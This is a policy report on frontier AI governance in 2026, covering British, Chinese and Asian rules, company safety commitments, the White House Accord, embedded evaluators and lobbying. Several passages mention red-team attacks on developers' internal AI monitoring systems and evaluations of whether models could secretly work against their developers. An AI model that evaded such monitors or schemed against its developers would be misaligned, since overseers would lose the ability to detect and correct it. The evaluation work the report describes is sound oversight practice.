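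In November, a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report, described in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, identifies ten weaknesses, including the lack of statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they apply different thresholds and judge their own compliance.

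The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could pause dangerous training or block a release. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable. This separation might help UK AISI stay on good terms with companies, though companies may share less with evaluators whose findings could lead a regulator to block a product.

### Burnham's position of November 30

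On November 30, Burnham told senior members of Parliament that humans must remain in control of AI. He read out parts of a letter he had received from UK AISI the day before, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but called itself "highly uncertain".

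Burnham proposed four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage risks, possibly as embedded evaluators.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham intends to seek agreement on these principles during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a bill. Weeks earlier, the Commons committee had recommended the opposite, warning that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham accepted,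 though, that governments might need to introduce some safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027.

Another bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, covers part of the problem. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the bill will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the bill apparently places no such duty on the agent's developer. Burnham acknowledged that the bill doesn't fully deal with AI.

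Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come partly from conversations with the labs, where some people thought governments needed to act. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to speak to OpenAI's Altman. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, asked whether the labs would accept Burnham's principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI for safety work. Without a law, Burnham can only ask Anthropic for that evidence.

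In July the British government moved UK AISI into the prime minister's office, the technology news site The Stack reported. The latest budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

### Registration and testing in China

China has no single AI law. Its main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year.

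The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there, so a developer may use an unregistered model for its own research. The rules therefore do not cover most automated AI research.

Chinese government technical requirements from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, specify what companies must test. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

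Chinese officials also test models themselves. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that local offices of China's regulator were asking models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot large numbers of questions, often on politically sensitive subjects. China therefore routinely gets early access to models, while Britain must negotiate for it and the EU gets it only when it demands it.

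The published tests mainly concern what a chatbot is allowed to say. A model that could help an expert attack a power grid might still pass them. Chinese officials could use registration to look for such abilities, and security agencies may already test for them in secret, but this is inferred, not documented.

China's official guidance covers more of the dangers that concern Western governments. The national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and the 2025 edition discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The framework is not binding, but Chinese companies may expect its recommendations to become standards or conditions for registration.

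### How DeepSeek and other Chinese developers answer to the state

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments that a government-backed industry alliance had organized. They promised to maintain safety teams, test models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits, and support safety research. Companies had made similar promises at the Seoul summit seven months earlier, but they had also promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them, which the Chinese commitments don't include.

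DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has had direct contact with China's leaders. On January 20, 2025, he attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang invited comments on the government's draft annual report. The following month he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders. State media reported both events but did not give a full account of what Liang said. His attendance shows that the leadership valued DeepSeek and had an opportunity to hear his advice, but not that he advised them on catastrophic risk or changed a policy.

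The state also influences Chinese companies' contact with foreigners. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In July 2026, officials and the companies that would be affected discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Chinese companies declined to meet congressional advisers that month, but it is less clear why. They may have been following instructions or seen little to gain.

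Chinese developers' lack of public disagreement with Beijing is weak evidence about what they tell officials, because a developer that disagrees has good reason to do so privately. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized Chinese developers for deferring to official guidance, but outsiders can easily mistake public silence for deference.

### Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, requires companies to cooperate with government measures but contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but it relies mostly on companies' concern for their reputations to get them to cooperate.

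South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses. Large foreign developers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

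On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry told companies to get government permission before offering undertested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

Singapore has used its good relations with the United States and China to bring researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting on priorities for safety research, with participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, sets out these research priorities and does not bind companies.

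### How the approaches compare

The table covers rules and policies for frontier models. Its entry on American competitiveness is based on the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which describes winning the AI race against China as one of President Trump's top priorities.

| State | Legal basis | Early access | Risks covered | What the public sees | Power to block a release | Place of national competitiveness |
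|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary code | Company documents by release, model on demand | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, rights | Summaries in some cases | Yes, against a particular model, but no prior approval | A stated aim, and a reason for delaying other AI rules |
| Britain | No frontier AI law | Voluntary, through UK AISI | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control | Many of UK AISI's results | No | Growth through AI, with close ties to American developers |
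| China | Binding rules for public services, guidance on frontier dangers | Compulsory before public launch | Mostly content in published tests, wider dangers in guidance | Names of registered services | Yes, by refusing registration | Official policy gives development and security equal weight |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, without fines | Voluntary | Misuse and harm in general | No compulsory frontier reports | No | Promotion is the law's main purpose |
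| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with small fines | No routine access | Safety risks of very large models | Notices that a service uses AI | No prior approval | Promotion and safety in one law |
| India | Existing laws and voluntary guidelines | Voluntary | Misuse and harm in general | No compulsory frontier reports | No prior approval since March 2024 | Guidelines favour innovation over restraint |
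| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | Voluntary | Mainly the reliability and misuse of AI products | Guidance and research | No prior approval | Trusted AI as a way to attract business |
| United States | State disclosure laws, no federal frontier law | Voluntary, through CAISI and security agencies | Cyber, weapons and loss of control | Company frameworks, but no current CAISI results | No general power, though officials used export controls in June 2026 | Beating China is a top priority |

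## Do companies keep the safety promises they make to governments?

Without a federal law on frontier models, American officials have relied mostly on companies' promises. Developers made one set to the White House in July 2023, another to the governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and a third to President Trump in September 2026. Leading developers have largely kept their promises to publish documents and give outside testers access, though sometimes late. They have a worse record on their promises to stop, which several companies rewrote before ever having to hold back a model under them.

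### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

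The commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House didn't appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to what all sixteen companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

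A zero on that commitment means the company published no evidence of keeping it. The company may still have good security and withhold the details because they could help thieves. Several of the later signatories, such as Adobe and Apple, were also not competing to build the most capable models, so a low average is weak evidence about the frontier developers.

After the change of president in 2025, it was unclear to whom companies were still accountable for these promises. Anthropic removed references to the Biden-era commitments from its website that spring. After reporters noticed, the company said it still stood by them and would show how its work matched them.

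Companies have kept their promise of outside testing better than their other promises, through agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, but this probably didn't break the promise, because the 2023 text didn't require testing by any particular outsider and American organizations had access to the model.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which risks become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Companies set their own thresholds, so they can comply by choosing lenient ones.

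Twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took until August.

Companies also released some models without safety reports or published the reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August. Before the report came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model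 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

Google's explanation relied on the term "experimental" and OpenAI's on "frontier", which the companies could define for themselves. California's SB 53 has since narrowed that freedom by legally defining "frontier" and setting a deadline for the report.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, six executives signed an AI accord with Trump: chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times reported that Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft had both signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

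Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
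- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

These terms go further than the 2023 commitments in that they cover models still in training. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model.

The Accord leaves the most important details to the companies. As Business Standard notes, it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Auditors report to the board committee, which can keep bad results from the public. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

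A company that breaks the Accord could still face legal trouble. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company misled its investors. Companies that did not sign may also be affected, because the Accord urges every frontier developer to adopt the four layers, and courts, customers and insurers may come to treat those layers as the normal standard of care.

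At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain its powers. There is no public record that he has set it up. On October 4 he announced a different body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office.

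The day after the announcement, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. Ferguson's agency is better placed to enforce it, because it can sue companies that deceive the public. The agency has also opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

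The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for recommending how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it also commissioned the president's science and technology council to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. David Sacks, who opposes Amodei's proposals for mandatory rules, co-chairs the council.

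On December 3, officials met the six signatories, who agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the Accord much easier to check. By the new year, outsiders can ask each signatory who its auditor is, although they may not learn what the auditor finds.

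### How the Future of Life Institute scores the companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index compares nine developers on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

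| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes, as Zhipu | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
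| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

Z.ai and Mistral therefore broke their Seoul promise to publish a framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may have given European regulators a framework that it has not published.

The reviewers also found a weakness in how the leading companies keep their promise of outside testing. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely. Testing this late satisfies a promise to test before release, but it comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. Almost no developer had an independent expert review its safety evaluations, and none had run experiments to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm.

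The index is a better guide to companies' safety practices than to whether they keep their promises. A developer that promises little and does all of it would still get a poor grade. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and had to assume that the companies' official reports were true. The evidence also predates the Accord and the summer's hacking incidents. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not.

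*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) coded annual reports and other public documents from 200 large listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Almost no company mentioned the risk of racing against competitors. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it. Still, the result suggests that a company can promise the president that it will monitor alignment and tell its shareholders very little about it.

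### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have mostly weakened their promises by rewriting their safety frameworks. The clearest examples concern what a company will do if a dangerous model is ready before its safeguards are.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than its competitor's.

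Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a danger threshold too early. According to the Future of Life Institute, later versions effectively cancelled this commitment. Google's explanation was that such protections reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic weakened its commitment later, in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it replaced this with a promise to consider a delay in circumstances that depend partly on its competitors. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping training while others continued would not help anyone. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that Meta had retreated from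 its pause commitment.

A reasonable argument for these clauses is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. An honest conditional promise may also be better than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. But when several companies reserve the right to match a competitor, one careless release can lead all of them to loosen their safeguards. The company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether its competitor's safeguards are good enough.

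The clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for what competitors do. So far this has had no consequences. The signatories promised to stop at thresholds they set themselves, and no government had the authority to decide whether a company had reached one.

### How much access do embedded evaluators get?

Some developers have also extended their promises. On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. They made these promises to the public, but the Accord soon included outside evaluation, and OpenAI presents its program as a way to keep its commitments under it.

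Outside review had been growing for a year. The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on its models' risks since October 2025, and a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. For one review, Anthropic let METR read five passages removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models.

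In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outside researchers much tighter access terms than its employees have. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

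Anthropic came closer to keeping its September promise. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

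Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

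OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in a detailed commentary.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, close to employee level | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
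| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential material redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Models and records from that run | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer project planned | No results on internal-only models |
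| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's staff | Mainly for OpenAI, with some findings public |

This falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

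OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation. It said that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's practices, so it could reveal a broken promise.

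Before announcing the program, OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face hack. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators, even approved ones.

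Competition also limits the access companies give evaluators. The companies fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and the information they most want to protect, such as how they train a model, can be what an evaluator needs to judge its risks. Their concern about security has some basis. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

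### What separates the promises that held

The promises that companies have kept usually did little to reduce their lead over competitors. A developer can publish a safety framework or give an outside tester access while it continues to train its next model, but a pause gives competitors time to catch up. The clearest cases of leading developers backing away from their promises involve promises to pause.

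The burden of keeping a promise does not explain every case. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in November it delayed training its next model. Neither action fulfilled a promise to a government, and in the first, Anthropic followed its own policy against a government's wishes. For their evaluator programs, Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises on the same day, under similar competitive pressure, but Anthropic granted much broader access. That difference probably reflects choices by each company's leaders, which outsiders can't predict from the wording of a pledge.

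It also matters whether outsiders can see that a company has broken a promise. Journalists and legislators noticed Google's late report and xAI's missed deadline, and both companies eventually published. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept its 2023 promise to protect its model weights until someone steals them. But visibility was not enough to preserve the pause commitments, since critics read the new versions and objected without effect.

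Officials have more influence when a company needs something from them. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation, and the two officials obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The concessions are in written agreements, and the attorneys general, as their states' chief law enforcement officers, are in a stronger position to object to a breach than the White House was in 2023.

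Even a legal duty that only requires disclosure can also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the law required them to report those emissions. AI safety is harder to measure than emissions, so a similar rule for AI companies could have a smaller effect.

By these standards, the Accord's signatories will probably meet most of their deadlines. Hiring an auditor and forming a committee take little time from development, and the White House has published the dates. But the Accord does not oblige any of the six companies to stop when an auditor finds a serious problem.

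## What do AI companies lobby for, and what has it changed?

Developers that make voluntary promises also try to shape the laws that might replace those promises. They lobby officials and publish legislative proposals, and some of their executives and investors fund election campaigns. Anthropic asks for a government veto over dangerous models, OpenAI wants mandatory testing without a veto, and Meta and Nvidia have campaigned mainly for wide access to AI.

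### Spending in Washington

Companies that lobby the US government report their spending to Congress every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Each amount was a company record. Google usually spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*).

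The newer companies are catching up on lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic, which asks for the strictest rules, spent about 60% more than OpenAI.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. But the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those would make the companies harder to compare but wouldn't change the sum, so the individual filings are the safer figures to use.

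Much of this lobbying has little to do with catastrophic risk. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, Nvidia on 6G networks and quantum computing, and Anthropic on children's online safety and who pays for data centers' electricity. But OpenAI also discussed cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Companies list subjects and bills in their filings but needn't state which side they took, so a rise in spending doesn't show whether a company wanted more regulation or less.

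### Two networks in the midterm elections

Far more money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with backing from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and other investors. Public First formed a few months later to counter it. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

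| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races then uncalled | 10 |
| New York primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Money alone also doesn't explain why Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the primary, because Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent in opposition.

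Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Some candidates the network backed later disagreed with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

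Anthropic (2026) says it has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network, on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC side, Sledge reports. The condition covers only Anthropic's money, so the nonprofit can spend that money on policy work and direct more of its other donations to campaigns. By June 30, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

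The pro-regulation network has now outspent its main opponent, although wealthy individuals also gave large sums outside both networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Brockman and his wife spent $50 million over the election cycle, primarily on Republican campaigns. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which was roughly true in 2025 but no longer is.

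### What five companies ask for

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published a plan for regulating AI in the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Altman suggested an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* emphasizes how much the three agree on. They differ most on whether a government can stop a company from releasing a model.

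| Company | Compulsory testing | Power to block a release | State laws | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by a qualified third party | Yes, from the start | Federal law should mostly be a minimum | No blanket ban, but tighter controls on chips and distillation |
| OpenAI | Yes, by CAISI once it has the capacity | No | Federal law should replace state laws on the same risks | Supports them within a national framework |
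| Google DeepMind | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Yes, once testing has proved reliable | One national standard | Same tests as closed models |
| Meta | Has agreed to voluntary outside audits | Has not asked for one | Opposes a patchwork of state rules | Wants powerful AI widely available |
| Nvidia | Has agreed to voluntary outside audits | Has not asked for one | Opposes a patchwork of state rules | Strongly in favour |

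OpenAI's plan, published on June 2, is a blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) reviews it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to launch. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan points out that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the launch.

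The AI watchdog Demis Hassabis has proposed would begin with voluntary tests up to 30 days before a model's release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before entering the US market. Most of its board members would be independent. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

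In June, Amodei proposed giving government the power to block deployment over biological, cyber, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, along with fines tied to a company's global revenue. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists other terms, including risk reports every six months and at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Anthropic's paid arrangement with the consultancy Accenture presumably wouldn't satisfy the rule on financial ties.

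On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes them:

- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Companies admit embedded evaluators.
- A powerful new model may have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to develop its successor.
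- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The June plan focused on whether the public could use a model. The November principles also cover what a company does with a model before anyone outside the company has access, which is when automated AI research takes place.

The companies differ less clearly on liability, meaning who pays when a model causes harm. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants existing law to stay in force, so that a company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm even if it has obeyed every AI regulation. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors", but its blueprint doesn't define the standard of care or specify whether compliance would count in a company's favour. Google told the White House in March 2025 that developers often can't see or control how others use their models and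 shouldn't be responsible when those users misuse them. Huang and Zuckerberg focused on other subjects in their summer essays.

The companies' preferences are easier to see in state bills, where they have to choose which text to support. In July, OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill weeks after Anthropic had endorsed a stronger version. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings, and it let the attorney general seek civil penalties. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

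### How their positions changed

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told senators that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI now supports mandatory testing, but still without a requirement for government approval. It has consistently asked for federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. In exchange, it offered the government a voluntary partnership in March 2025 and binding duties in 2026. It may have offered more the second time because states had passed laws in the meantime and Congress had refused to override them without getting something in return.

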